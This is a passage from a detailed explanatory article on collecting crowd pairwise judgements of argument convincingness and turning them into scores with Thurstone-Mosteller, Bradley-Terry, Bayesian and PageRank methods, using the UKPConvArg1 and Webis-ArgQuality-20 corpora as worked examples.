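# Ranking convincing arguments from pairwise judgements with Bayesian preference learning

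## The problem: scoring arguments when there are no correct scores

Computational argumentation is the branch of natural language processing that finds, analyses and evaluates arguments in text. One of its tasks is to rank arguments by how convincing readers find them, so that someone with hundreds of comments to read on a disputed question can start with the most convincing ones from each side. A program that ranks arguments has to learn from examples, but nobody has a list of correct convincingness scores to give it. Researchers can, however, cheaply collect many judgements from people who read two arguments and pick the more convincing one. Preference learning uses statistical methods to turn these choices into scores.

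Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a pair of arguments from an online debate over whether William Farquhar or Stamford Raffles deserves credit for founding Singapore. Both arguments are for Raffles. The first, typed in capitals, is that Farquhar had to follow Raffles, his boss. The second is about the town plan Raffles conceived to turn Singapore into a modern city. Crowd workers, who are paid small sums to do short tasks online, labelled the pair three times. They preferred the town plan argument twice and the argument in capitals once.

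There is no answer key to show that the dissenter was wrong. A majority vote would record a win for the town plan but not how close the vote was. Asking more people would help, but it costs money, and a thousand arguments form hundreds of thousands of possible pairs.

### What the words mean

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) use "argument" to mean a single comment that directly addresses a debate question. They built UKPConvArg1, the corpus on which Simpson and Gurevych tested their method. Each topic in that corpus is a question and one side of it, so every debate has two topics. The two arguments in a pair always come from the same topic.

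Convincingness is how persuasive readers judge an argument to be. It differs from truth. Habernal and Gurevych told their workers not to judge whether the proposition was true or express their own position. It also differs from measured persuasion, which would require asking people what they believed before and after reading. An argument can be highly convincing in this sense even if it is false or changes nobody's mind.

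A pairwise label records which of two arguments one judge finds more convincing, or that the judge considers them tied. "A is more convincing than B" is usually written A ≻ B. A gold standard is a set of reference labels or scores that researchers treat as correct when they train or test a program, though for convincingness it only summarizes crowd opinion.

The last term is the latent score, an unobserved number that a model assigns to each argument to explain the judges' choices. The idea is common in social science. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) use it in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* for properties such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement, which comes in degrees but cannot be measured directly from the text.

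### Comparing instead of rating

The obvious alternative is to ask people to score arguments directly, but their scores agree poorly. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) review an earlier study in which three experts rated arguments from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the aspect, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Part of the trouble is that one person's 2 may be another's 3, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. Raters may also see the step from 1 to 2 as smaller or larger than the step from 2 to 3, although most analyses assume the steps are equal. When a rater compares two arguments instead, any harshness applies to both and cancels out.

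The most direct evidence on arguments comes from *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM, 2019), which collected both kinds of judgement on the same material. For single arguments, judges said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech, and the share of yes answers was the score. For pairs, they said which argument most people would prefer. Average agreement between judges, again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect, was 0.1 on the single arguments and 0.42 on the pairs.

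That gap overstates the advantage of comparison. Toledo and colleagues only paired arguments whose single scores differed by at least 0.2, which removed the hard cases. In the pair task they also discarded judges who agreed too little with the others about quality, a filter they did not apply to the yes-or-no question. The two methods also favoured the same argument more often than the agreement figures would suggest. The argument with the higher single score won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of those where the scores differed by more than 0.5. One person's ratings are very noisy, but averages over a dozen people contain much of the same information as direct comparisons.

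Evidence from outside argumentation also favours comparison, but unevenly. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with 100 crowd workers each, randomly assigning each worker to give either numbers or comparisons. They then converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors in the same way. Comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. When workers judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. Advertising taglines, which workers judged on originality, clarity and relevance, had no true answer, so the study counted disagreement between workers as error. This was 29% with comparisons and 31% with numbers. Taglines are the closest of the seven to arguments, and they showed the smallest gain. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, a 2021 study of computer-generated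 gestures, the two methods also gave similar results, although a comparison took 25 seconds and a rating 31.

A stronger reason than speed for comparing arguments instead of scoring them is that judges do not have to share a scale, or even have one.

Pairwise comparisons do not produce scores, and each carries at most one bit of information, where a rating from 0 to 100 could carry several. However, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as judgements accumulate, apart from constant factors. The choice between them therefore depends on how noisy each judgement is.

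Pairwise judgements also cannot show how convincing an argument is in absolute terms, however many are collected. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every argument's score changes no prediction. Analysts have to set the level by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. The labels therefore cannot show whether the top-ranked argument is excellent or only the least bad of a poor set.

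Comparisons also give no common scale across topics. If judges never compare an argument about Singapore with one about school sports, an analyst could add 10 to every Singapore score and still fit the labels equally well. Shah and Balakrishnan's result requires a connected set of comparisons, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any argument to any other. Researchers break this condition on purpose when they build argument corpora. Habernal and Gurevych kept to pairs on the same side of the same question because judges find it hard to put aside their convictions about matters such as faith or sexuality. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, likewise compare arguments only within a topic. The restriction protects the labels from bias, but it also means that scores from different debates can't be compared using the labels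 alone.

### Two formulas for a choice

Inferring latent scores from labels requires a model of how scores lead to choices. L. L. Thurstone proposed one in 1927, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) explains the reasoning step by step.

Suppose argument A has latent score f(A). A judge who reads it does not perceive exactly f(A), but f(A) plus some random noise, which covers both differences between people and one person's changes of mind from day to day. The same goes for B, and the judge picks whichever seems more convincing at that moment. If the noise on each argument follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1, and the two noises are independent, then the difference between the two perceived values is also normal, with mean f(A) − f(B) and variance 2. The judge picks A whenever that difference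 is above zero. This happens with probability

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / √2 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Simpson and Gurevych build on it.

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Many papers write the same model using a positive strength γ = e^s for each argument, so that P(A ≻ B) = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)). An argument four times as strong as its rival wins four times for every loss.

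Both formulas give 50% when the scores are equal and approach certainty as the gap widens. Their units differ, so a gap of 1 gives a different probability in each. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the practical differences minor and the choice a matter of preference.

### Three arguments, ten judgements

In a small example, five judges compare argument A with argument B, and four prefer A. Five judges compare B with a third argument, C, and four prefer B. Nobody compares A with C.

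Fitting a model here means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable (maximum likelihood). With only these two comparisons, the best scores reproduce the observed 80% exactly in each. In Bradley-Terry, 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the gap between the two scores is ln 4. In Thurstone-Mosteller, the gap is about √2 × 0.842, because Φ(0.842) ≈ 0.8. In both models, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps in the two comparisons.

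| | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone-Mosteller |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B, and between B and C | 1.386 | 1.190 |
| Gap between A and C | 2.773 | 2.380 |
| Probability that a judge prefers A to C | 16/17, or 94% | about 95% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, A is 4 times as strong as B and B is 4 times as strong as C, so A is 16 times as strong as C and should beat C 16 times in 17.

Users of such a system may want a score for each argument, a ranking, or a prediction for a particular pair, and this calculation gives all three. With C fixed at zero, the Bradley-Terry scores for A, B and C are about 2.77, 1.39 and 0. Sorting the scores gives the ranking A, B, C, and putting any two into the formula gives a prediction for that pair, including the pair nobody judged. Methods that aim at only one output have trouble with the others. Simpson and Gurevych point out that a classifier trained to pick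 the winner of a pair yields no scores, and gives a ranked list only after predicting a large number of pairs. A model that learns an ordering directly cannot express how far first place is ahead of second.

Adding the gaps assumes that people judge convincingness along a single line. But judges might prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its emotional force. Such a cycle violates transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If the cycle is perfectly balanced, either model can only give the three arguments equal scores and a 50% chance of winning each comparison. Toledo and colleagues found transitivity in 96.2% of the 892 triples for which they had all three comparisons. However, they had selected pairs with clearly different ratings, so their sample contained few close contests, where cycles are most likely.

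### What a few labels can support

A more immediate problem with the 94% is that it rests on only ten judgements. If the judges had chosen at random, A would still have won at least four of its five comparisons with B about 19% of the time. If A had won all five, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between their scores would have been infinite. Unanimous results are common when only a handful of people judge each pair.

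Bayes' rule offers a way to infer the scores from the labels. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible scores before any labels come in. For each possible set of scores, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the observed labels given those scores, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution over scores after taking the labels into account.

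For the Singapore pair, suppose for simplicity that readers prefer the town plan 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, with each possibility equally likely beforehand. The labels were a win, a loss and a win for the town plan. Their probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128, under the first possibility, 0.125 under the second and 0.032 under the third. After rescaling, the posterior probabilities are about 45%, 44% and 11%. The labels make it unlikely that readers favour the argument in capitals, but they hardly distinguish a strong preference for the town plan from no preference at all. Averaged over the three possibilities, the chance that the next reader picks the town plan is about 60%, which is closer to 50% than the two-thirds suggested by a simple count.

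A real model works with a continuous range of scores and thousands of labels. In the Gaussian process model that Simpson and Gurevych use, the prior restrains extreme scores and also makes similar scores more likely for arguments with similar wording. This lets the model score an argument that no judge has seen.

### What "without gold-standard labels" means

Simpson and Gurevych present their method as a way to identify convincing arguments "in the absence of gold-standard ratings or rankings". The method still needs many human judgements, but nobody has to decide beforehand which of them are correct or give any argument a numerical score. The three conflicting Singapore labels can go into training as they are, and the model treats the conflict as evidence that the scores are close or the judges noisy.

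Testing a model's predictions still requires something to compare them with. Even when Simpson and Gurevych trained on raw, contradictory crowd labels, they measured success against gold labels and gold rankings. Habernal and Gurevych had produced these references by combining and cleaning the same crowd's votes with separate algorithms. A high score therefore means that the model recovers the crowd's combined opinion from its raw votes. Where no combined opinion exists, one can hold back some of the raw labels and test how well the model predicts them, but these labels then serve as the reference, and they are noisy. If judges split two to one on a pair, even the best single prediction disagrees with a third of them.

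## Collecting the comparisons: what to ask, which pairs, how many judges

Habernal and Gurevych took the arguments for UKPConvArg1 from two debate websites, Createdebate and ProCon, where the question and side of each comment are known. They kept debates with at least 25 comments of 10 to 110 words that answered the question directly, and removed silly debates such as Superman against Batman. This left 16 debates, and each side of a debate counted as a topic, giving 32 topics. They drew 25 to 35 arguments at random from each topic, 1,052 in all, and formed every possible pair within the topic. A topic with n arguments has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a typical topic of 33 arguments has 528. The whole corpus has 16,927 pairs.

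Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the question, the side being argued, and two arguments presented in random order. They rated the first argument as more convincing than the second, less convincing, or equally convincing, and had to give a reason of 30 to 140 characters. Five workers judged each pair, and some 3,900 people made about 85,000 judgements over six weeks. The total cost was 5,520 dollars including pilot studies and bonuses, or about 6.5 cents per judgement.

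One pair came from a debate on whether schools should make physical education mandatory. In the first argument, which was badly spelled, the writer blamed lack of exercise for 112,000 deaths that year. In the second, the writer claimed that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing except physical education. Four workers preferred the first, citing its statistics, its focus on health or the harshness of the second. The fifth called a tie because neither argument included evidence. Workers were told not to judge whether arguments were true, so they did not have to check the figure of 112,000 deaths.

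Each label takes longer when workers write a reason, but the reasons make careless work easier to spot. Habernal and Gurevych read them all and rejected 1,161 submissions from workers who repeatedly pasted the same reason, copied phrases from the arguments, argued for their own opinion or wrote nonsense.

### Why both arguments come from the same side

Pairing arguments from the same side limits the influence of workers' convictions. If both arguments defend atheism, a religious worker's faith counts against both and mostly cancels out. Workers could also state their own views. Of those who took part, 66% had no view on the topic, 20% agreed with the side they were judging and 14% disagreed. Habernal and Gurevych concluded that there should be no systematic bias. Workers with opinions were a minority and fairly balanced, but a worker who opposes a position might still favour its mildest defence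 over its strongest. Comparing supporters' and opponents' choices on the same pairs would test this more directly.

Other researchers have mixed the two sides of a topic. Webis-ArgQuality-20 (Gienapp and colleagues, 2020) has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and pools both sides of each. For *Are You Convinced?* (2019), Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues collected judgements on pairs of evidence sentences from Wikipedia, nearly half of them from opposite sides. They then trained a neural network to predict the winners on topics it had not seen. Its accuracy was between 69% and 72% whether the test pairs came from the same side, opposite sides or a mixture. If the judges' opinions had strongly affected the opposite-side labels, those labels should have been harder to predict. However, each test set had only 385 pairs, and sentences from Wikipedia probably provoke less partisanship than comments on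 a debate site.

### How well one worker can do

Habernal and Gurevych reported a human accuracy of 0.935 from their pilot study, and later used it as an upper bound for their programs. They first estimated the correct label for each pair with MACE, a program that uses the votes to infer the most likely label and each worker's reliability. The accuracy is the share of pairs on which this label matched the answer of the worker MACE ranked highest among those who had judged the pair. That worker ranked about eleventh overall on average, so the result did not depend on one exceptional person.

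The worker's own vote helped to determine the label, which raises the agreement between them. Even if five people chose between two arguments by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time. MACE raises the agreement further by giving more weight to the workers it estimates to be more reliable, and the test then selects the worker with the highest estimate. The 0.935 therefore shows that a competent worker rarely departs from the crowd's combined verdict, but not how often a new reader would agree with that verdict. A program could also score above 0.935.

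Comparing two separate groups avoids the circularity. Gleize and colleagues had in-house experts and crowd workers label 105 pairs, and dropped 21 on which either group was too divided to pick a winner. The groups agreed on 84% of the rest. Toledo and colleagues had crowd workers relabel 500 pairs a few months after the first round. The share of judges who preferred the first argument in a pair correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds, but the sample included only pairs on which at least 70% of judges agreed. Both results measure whether new judges would repeat the verdict, as a ceiling should, but neither is a ceiling for UKPConvArg1, whose arguments vary much more in quality.

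### What to ask

If workers are asked only which argument is more convincing, each must decide what makes an argument convincing. Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of the reasons workers wrote for their choices and found that they rewarded examples, facts and coherent reasoning, but also moral appeals and calm presentation. One worker marked an argument down for presenting both viewpoints instead of choosing a side.

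Gienapp and colleagues tried to separate the logical, rhetorical and dialectical qualities that argumentation theorists distinguish. They asked workers which text had the better logical structure, which had the better style of speech, and which would be more useful in a debate. Workers answered each question in a separate task, with a good and a bad example to guide them.

The answers overlapped a good deal. Scores for style correlated at 0.63 with scores for logic and 0.61 with scores for usefulness, while logic and usefulness correlated at 0.55. A single underlying factor, to which all three contributed about equally, accounted for 73% of the variation. Gienapp and colleagues take this as a sign of a general argument quality, and they combine the three scores into one. However, the correlations cannot rule out that workers answered all three questions from the same overall impression. Either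 way, asking three questions takes three times as many judgements as asking one, but provides much less than three times the information.

Toledo and colleagues asked which argument most people would prefer, so judges had to set aside their own tastes and predict other people's. That wording therefore suits a collector who wants a single ranking for a general audience. It's a poor choice for studying how readers differ, because a judge who prefers the emotional argument may correctly predict that most people won't, and choose the other one.

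Gleize and colleagues asked workers which piece of evidence was more convincing, and which they would rather use in a conversation if they could give only one. The answers can differ, because a speaker might avoid a convincing statistic that is awkward to explain aloud.

Agreement between judges was 0.33 on the pairs collected by Gleize and colleagues and 0.42 on those collected by Toledo and colleagues. This difference can't be attributed to the wording, because the two projects also used different texts and filtered workers differently. Finding out which wording works better would require testing both on the same pairs.

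### Whether to allow ties

*UKP Convincing Arguments v1* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2020), the full public release of the corpus, contains 16,081 labelled pairs, about a fifth of which are ties. Forcing workers to choose would have turned many of these ties into random choices. But ties can make the labels contradict one another. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a judge may reasonably call both pairs equal and still see that A is better than C. Habernal and Gurevych added labelled pairs to a graph in random order until a contradiction appeared. This took 44 pairs on average with ties included and 84 without them. Part of the difference is due to their method, which merged tied arguments into a single node and so made contradictions easier to produce.

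A model can also treat a tie as a third outcome. Gienapp and colleagues use an extension of Bradley-Terry that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that judges can't tell two arguments apart when their scores are closer than some threshold τ. Writing θ for e^τ and γ for an argument's strength, as before, the probabilities are

P(A ≻ B) = γ(A) / (γ(A) + θγ(B))

P(tie) = γ(A)γ(B)(θ² − 1) / ((γ(A) + θγ(B))(θγ(A) + γ(B)))

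With θ = 1, the second formula gives zero and the first becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry. With θ = 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. If A is four times as strong as B, it wins 73% of the time, loses 14% and ties 13%. The fitting procedure estimates τ and the scores together from the labels. Ocampo and colleagues used a simpler method on the same corpus, counting each tie as one win for each argument.

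All of this assumes that a tie means the arguments are close, and the evidence from research on AI models is mixed. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied people's choices between the outputs of AI models and found that ties do concentrate in close contests, so discarding them makes preferences look clearer than they are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined similar contests between chatbots, in which 30% to 40% of results were draws. It links draws to very easy or highly objective questions, and reports that rating systems predicted results 1% to 3% better when they ignored draws. For arguments, the most likely equivalent is a pair in which both are so bad that the worker does not care to choose. The fifth worker on physical education may have been in that position. Keeping ties in the data is safer, since an analyst can drop them later but cannot recover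 a tie from a forced choice.

### Which pairs to compare

Judging every pair is practical for 33 arguments, but 1,000 arguments form 499,500 pairs. A collector has to leave out most of those pairs and choose the rest so that they still connect all the arguments.

One design puts the arguments in a ring in random order and compares those a fixed number of places apart. But with 32 arguments and a step of two, the odd-numbered arguments are never compared with the even-numbered ones. Another design divides the arguments into a row of groups and compares each group with the next, but the groups at the two ends get fewer comparisons than the rest. Gienapp and colleagues combined the two designs by shuffling the n arguments, dividing them into k equal groups and placing the groups in a ring. Judges then compare every pair within a group and every pair that spans two neighbouring groups.

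The cost is easy to work out. Each group has n/k arguments, so the k groups contain k × (n/k)(n/k − 1)/2 internal pairs. There are also k borders between neighbours, with (n/k)² pairs across each. Together this makes

c = 3n²/2k − n/2

comparisons. With 32 arguments in 8 groups of 4, there are 48 pairs within groups and 128 across borders, or 176 of the 496 possible pairs. Every argument meets 11 opponents, 3 from its own group and 8 from the neighbouring groups.

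Gienapp and colleagues tested how leaving out pairs affects the scores, using 20 topics of 32 arguments each from UKPConvArg1, which has five judgements for every pair. They fitted their model to all of these judgements, then to smaller samples, and correlated the scores from the samples with those from the full set.

| Groups (k) | Pairs compared | Correlation with one judgement per pair | Correlation with five judgements per pair |
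|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 496 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 368 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 176 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 80 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The baseline in this table is the same model fitted to all the data, so the top right figure is exactly 1. A correlation of 0.92 means that a collector who bought 368 judgements would have got scores close to those from the full set of about 2,500. Both sets of scores could still misjudge convincingness. If workers across the corpus favoured long arguments, for example, the small sample and the full set would share that bias and still correlate well. The small samples are also part of the full set, so judgements from new workers would probably agree with the baseline somewhat less.

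Another option is to choose each pair based on the answers so far. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that, in a simulation with 100 items and about 550 comparisons, a tournament that paired items with similar running scores gave better results than random pairs. But *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites a warning by the assessment researcher Bramley that choosing pairs adaptively can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Fixing the pairs in advance also lets many workers judge them at the same time.

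### Where the 93% saving comes from

For Webis-ArgQuality-20, Gienapp and colleagues used 8 groups and one worker per pair. They paid 8 cents for each batch of five comparisons, and the 41,859 judgements cost $805.54, or about 2 cents each. They say this took 93.17% less effort than Habernal and Gurevych's approach.

The average topic had 64 arguments and 2,043 possible pairs. Workers judged 698 of those pairs once each, which is 6.83% of the 10,215 judgements needed for five workers to judge every pair. The sampling design cut the number of pairs by a factor of 2.9, and using one worker per pair instead of five cut the work by a further factor of 5. Judging every pair once, without the sampling design, would have reduced the number of judgements by 80%.

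The same distinction applies to the claim by Gienapp and colleagues that 14% of the full comparison set is enough for near-perfect rankings. The 14% is a share of judgements, reached by keeping only one worker out of five. In the row they refer to, with 4 groups, workers still judge 368 of 496 pairs, or 74%.

Sampling saves a much larger share of the comparisons in larger collections. If the groups stay at 8 arguments while their number grows, each argument is still compared with 23 others, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n instead of n². A thousand arguments would then need 11,500 comparisons. The Webis topics, with 64 arguments in 8 groups, also compared each argument with about 23 others. That is as many as in the row with 4 groups above, so the 0.82 for 8 groups probably understates the quality of the Webis scores. With a thousand arguments, though, the ring has 125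 groups, and arguments on opposite sides are connected only through a chain of about sixty groups, along which errors can build up. Gienapp and colleagues advise a trial run before using their design on a very different number of items.

### One judge per pair or many

A single judgement is weak evidence of which option in a pair people prefer. Lee gives a rule of thumb for how many judges are needed to detect a preference nine times out of ten at the usual 5% significance level. If a share p of judges prefer one option, and δ is the distance of p from one half, the number is about 2.63/δ². A preference of 80 to 20 takes about 29 judges and one of 60 to 40 takes 263, so neither one judge per pair nor five can settle a close contest.

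The model can rank arguments without a reliable result for every pair, because it combines the results from all of an argument's comparisons. Judging more pairs adds new opponents, whereas repeating a pair only makes one result more certain. In the experiment by Gienapp and colleagues, one judgement on each of 176 pairs gave a correlation of 0.82, while two judgements on each of 80 pairs, a similar total, gave 0.78. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice.

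A collector who wants to know how much people disagree needs more judges per pair. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated different ways of spending a fixed budget, using data in which people labelled comments and conversations for toxicity, safety and similar properties. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which summarises that work, reports that adding items helps more when predicting the majority view, but that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten people per item. People labelled single texts rather than comparing pairs, but the same reasoning applies. Webis-ArgQuality-20 has one worker per pair, so nobody can calculate how well its workers agreed, or tell a pair that would split readers evenly from one with an obvious winner.

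The budget depends on the purpose. About 2,500 judgements are enough to judge every pair of 32 arguments five times, or to rank about 215 arguments in groups of 8 with one judgement per pair. A collector who wants a broad ranking and some idea of how much judges disagree could spend most of the money on single judgements per pair, and have ten or more people judge each pair in a small random set. Recording which worker gave each answer costs nothing and allows the collector to study individual judges later.

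### Signs of bad data

Simple counts can reveal some faults in the judgements. Habernal and Gurevych shuffled the order of each pair, so the first and second arguments should win about equally often. In the full release they won 6,398 and 6,394 times, so workers as a group did not favour either position. A clear imbalance would have suggested that many were clicking without reading.

Many researchers also hide test questions with known answers among the real ones. Gleize and colleagues made theirs by pairing genuine evidence with a sentence that earlier judges had rejected as evidence. They discarded 23 of their 92 workers based on this and other checks. Toledo and colleagues took some test questions from pairs on which at least 90% of judges had agreed, and dropped anyone who failed 30% or more. Such questions catch people who aren't reading, but they can also remove careful readers with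 unusual tastes, which raises agreement among the remaining workers.

Ocampo and colleagues point out that quality control in the Webis corpus relied on admitting only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. This rate summarises a worker's past performance but doesn't show whether they paid attention to a particular pair.

A preference for long texts is the hardest sign to interpret. In the Webis corpus, word count correlated with the scores at 0.65 for style, 0.64 for logic and 0.63 for usefulness in debate. Workers who were paid by the task could have been picking the longer text without reading it. When Gienapp and colleagues looked only at the 869 arguments of more than 100 words, the correlations fell to 0.37, 0.37 and 0.28. They conclude that much of the effect comes from very short texts that deserve low scores, because stating and justifying a claim takes more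 than a few words. That is plausible, but the drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the short texts narrows the range of lengths, which would lower the correlations anyway.

UKPConvArg1 has the same tendency. Gleize and colleagues found that always choosing the longer argument picks the winner in 77% of its cleaned pairs, four percentage points below the best trained model they tested. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, ranked all the arguments by length alone and did slightly better than the strongest of the original programs, with a rank correlation of 0.425 against 0.402. But workers most often wrote that the winner had more details, facts or examples, and these make an argument longer. Length can therefore be a by-product of what convinced workers, as well as a shortcut for those who weren't reading carefully.

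To reduce the influence of length, Toledo and colleagues paired arguments whose lengths differed by at most 20%, and Gleize and colleagues allowed 30%. Choosing the longer argument then agreed with the judges only 55% and 53% of the time, respectively. Matching lengths forces judges and programs to rely on something else, but it also excludes pairs in which a detailed argument rightly beats a one-line assertion.

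## From contradictory judgements to scores: cleaning, PageRank and Bradley-Terry

The five workers who judge a pair of arguments often disagree. Even when a vote settles every pair, the verdicts can contradict one another by forming a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Habernal and Gurevych handled these problems with a pipeline that estimated a single label for each pair, removed pairs that formed cycles, turned the labels into scores, and trained programs on the results. A Bradley-Terry model can replace most of these steps because it accepts contradictory labels.

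### Deciding whose votes to trust

A majority vote gives careless workers the same weight as careful ones. Weighting workers by their accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy requires the correct labels, which the vote is meant to find. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by estimating the labels and the workers' reliability together.

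MACE assumes that every item has one true label. On each item, a worker either copies the true label, with a probability θ that differs between workers, or "spams" by following a fixed habit regardless of the item, such as always clicking the first option. The program starts from random guesses about the workers and calculates how probable each label is for each item. It then uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of the workers, and repeats both steps. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the solution that made the observed votes most probable.

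Suppose two workers with θ = 0.9 prefer argument A, and three with θ = 0.2 prefer B. The possible labels are A, B and a tie, and a worker who spams picks each with equal probability. A reliable worker then gives the true label with probability 0.933 and each wrong label with probability 0.033, a ratio of 28 to 1. For an unreliable worker, the ratio is only 1.75 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for each label's votes gives A a weight of 28² = 784, B a weight of 1.75³ ≈ 5.4 and a tie a weight of 1. The probability that A is the true winner is therefore about 99%, although most workers chose B.

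Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. MACE labelled 93% of items correctly in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90% for majority voting. The figures were 94% and 93% for the order of events, and both methods reached 99% for the meanings of ambiguous words.

Those tasks have correct answers, whereas two careful readers can disagree about which argument is more convincing. MACE also does not account for some items being harder than others. If readers split 60 to 40 on a pair, it can only treat the minority's votes as spam. A worker with unusual tastes therefore loses influence on every pair they judged, including those where taste made no difference.

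MACE can also leave out its least certain labels. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the possible labels. Habernal and Gurevych set the threshold at 0.95, which keeps the 95% of pairs with the lowest entropy but does not mean that each remaining label is 95% certain. This removed about 26 of the 529 pairs in an average topic. As with a majority vote, the single label left for each pair does not show how close the vote was.

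### Discarding pairs that form cycles

Habernal and Gurevych next built a graph for each topic, with a point for every argument and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. They excluded ties, about 103 per topic, which left 400 pairs. They added these one at a time and discarded any pair that completed a cycle.

The result depends on the order in which the procedure adds pairs. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but one label mistakenly puts C above A. If the procedure adds the mistaken label first and A's win over B second, B's win over C completes a cycle, so the procedure discards that correct label and keeps the mistaken one.

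To reduce this risk, Habernal and Gurevych sorted the pairs by a reliability weight:

w = σ( sum of c for workers who agree with the label − 10 × sum of c for workers who don't )

Here c is MACE's estimate of a worker's competence, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If all five workers have a competence of 0.8, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.98, but one dissenting vote reduces it to 0.008. The physical education pair, with four votes for one argument and one for a tie, would therefore have entered after almost all the unanimous pairs.

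They also tried random and reverse orders to see how much the sorting mattered. The figures are averages over the 32 topics.

| Order of entry | Pairs added before the first cycle | Pairs discarded, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable first | 199 | 35 |
| Random | 84 | 42 |
| Least reliable first | 37 | 60 |

Habernal and Gurevych added the most reliable pairs first, which left 11,650 pairs across all topics. They released these pairs as UKPConvArgStrict and used them to train and test programs that pick the more convincing argument in a pair.

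### Is convincingness a total order?

In a strict total order, one of any two items ranks above the other, and there are no cycles. Habernal and Gurevych conclude that convincingness has these properties if ties are excluded, though they also call this a working hypothesis. Gienapp and colleagues object that there is no apparent prior evidence for it.

One measure Habernal and Gurevych report cannot settle the question. For arguments joined both by a direct arrow and by a longer chain of arrows, they divided the length of the longest chain by that of the direct route. The ratio averaged 10.8, so a direct preference for A over Z typically went with a chain of about eleven wins from A to Z. The direct arrow had to agree with the chain, because the procedure had already discarded every label that pointed the other way. The average was even slightly higher, at 11.3, when the least reliable pairs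 entered first.

The number of discarded pairs is better evidence, because each discarded pair is a contradiction. When the procedure starts with the most reliable pairs, a single ordering of the arguments fits at least 365 of the 400 labels, or 91%. If workers had labelled at random, the procedure would have discarded far more, because the early labels would have mostly fixed the order and each later one would have had an even chance of contradicting it. By a rough calculation, random labels on 33 arguments would produce a first cycle after about 35 pairs. The first cycle appeared after 199 pairs when the procedure started with the most reliable labels, but after only 37, hardly better than chance, when it started with the least reliable.

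The 35 contradictions could have come from noise. Suppose judges prefer argument A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they then prefer A to C 69% of the time. If one judge labels each pair, the labels form a cycle in 22% of cases, even though the underlying order is consistent.

Some cycles could also be genuine, because a group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If a third of readers rank the arguments A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The procedure would delete one of these three verdicts as if it were a mistake. Asking many more people about the pairs in a cycle would help to show whether it is genuine, since cycles due to noise should disappear.

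The study therefore suggests that most of the crowd's clear judgements are consistent with a single ranking. This is weaker than a total order, but it is enough to make scores useful. The study provides less evidence about closely matched arguments, because Habernal and Gurevych removed almost a quarter of the pairs as ties or uncertain labels before their analysis.

### Turning arrows into scores

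Habernal and Gurevych scored each argument with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. *The PageRank Algorithm*, part of the documentation for the graph software library GraphStream, describes it using a surfer who moves between points in a graph. At each step, the surfer follows a randomly chosen outgoing arrow with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random point. A point's score is the probability of finding the surfer there.

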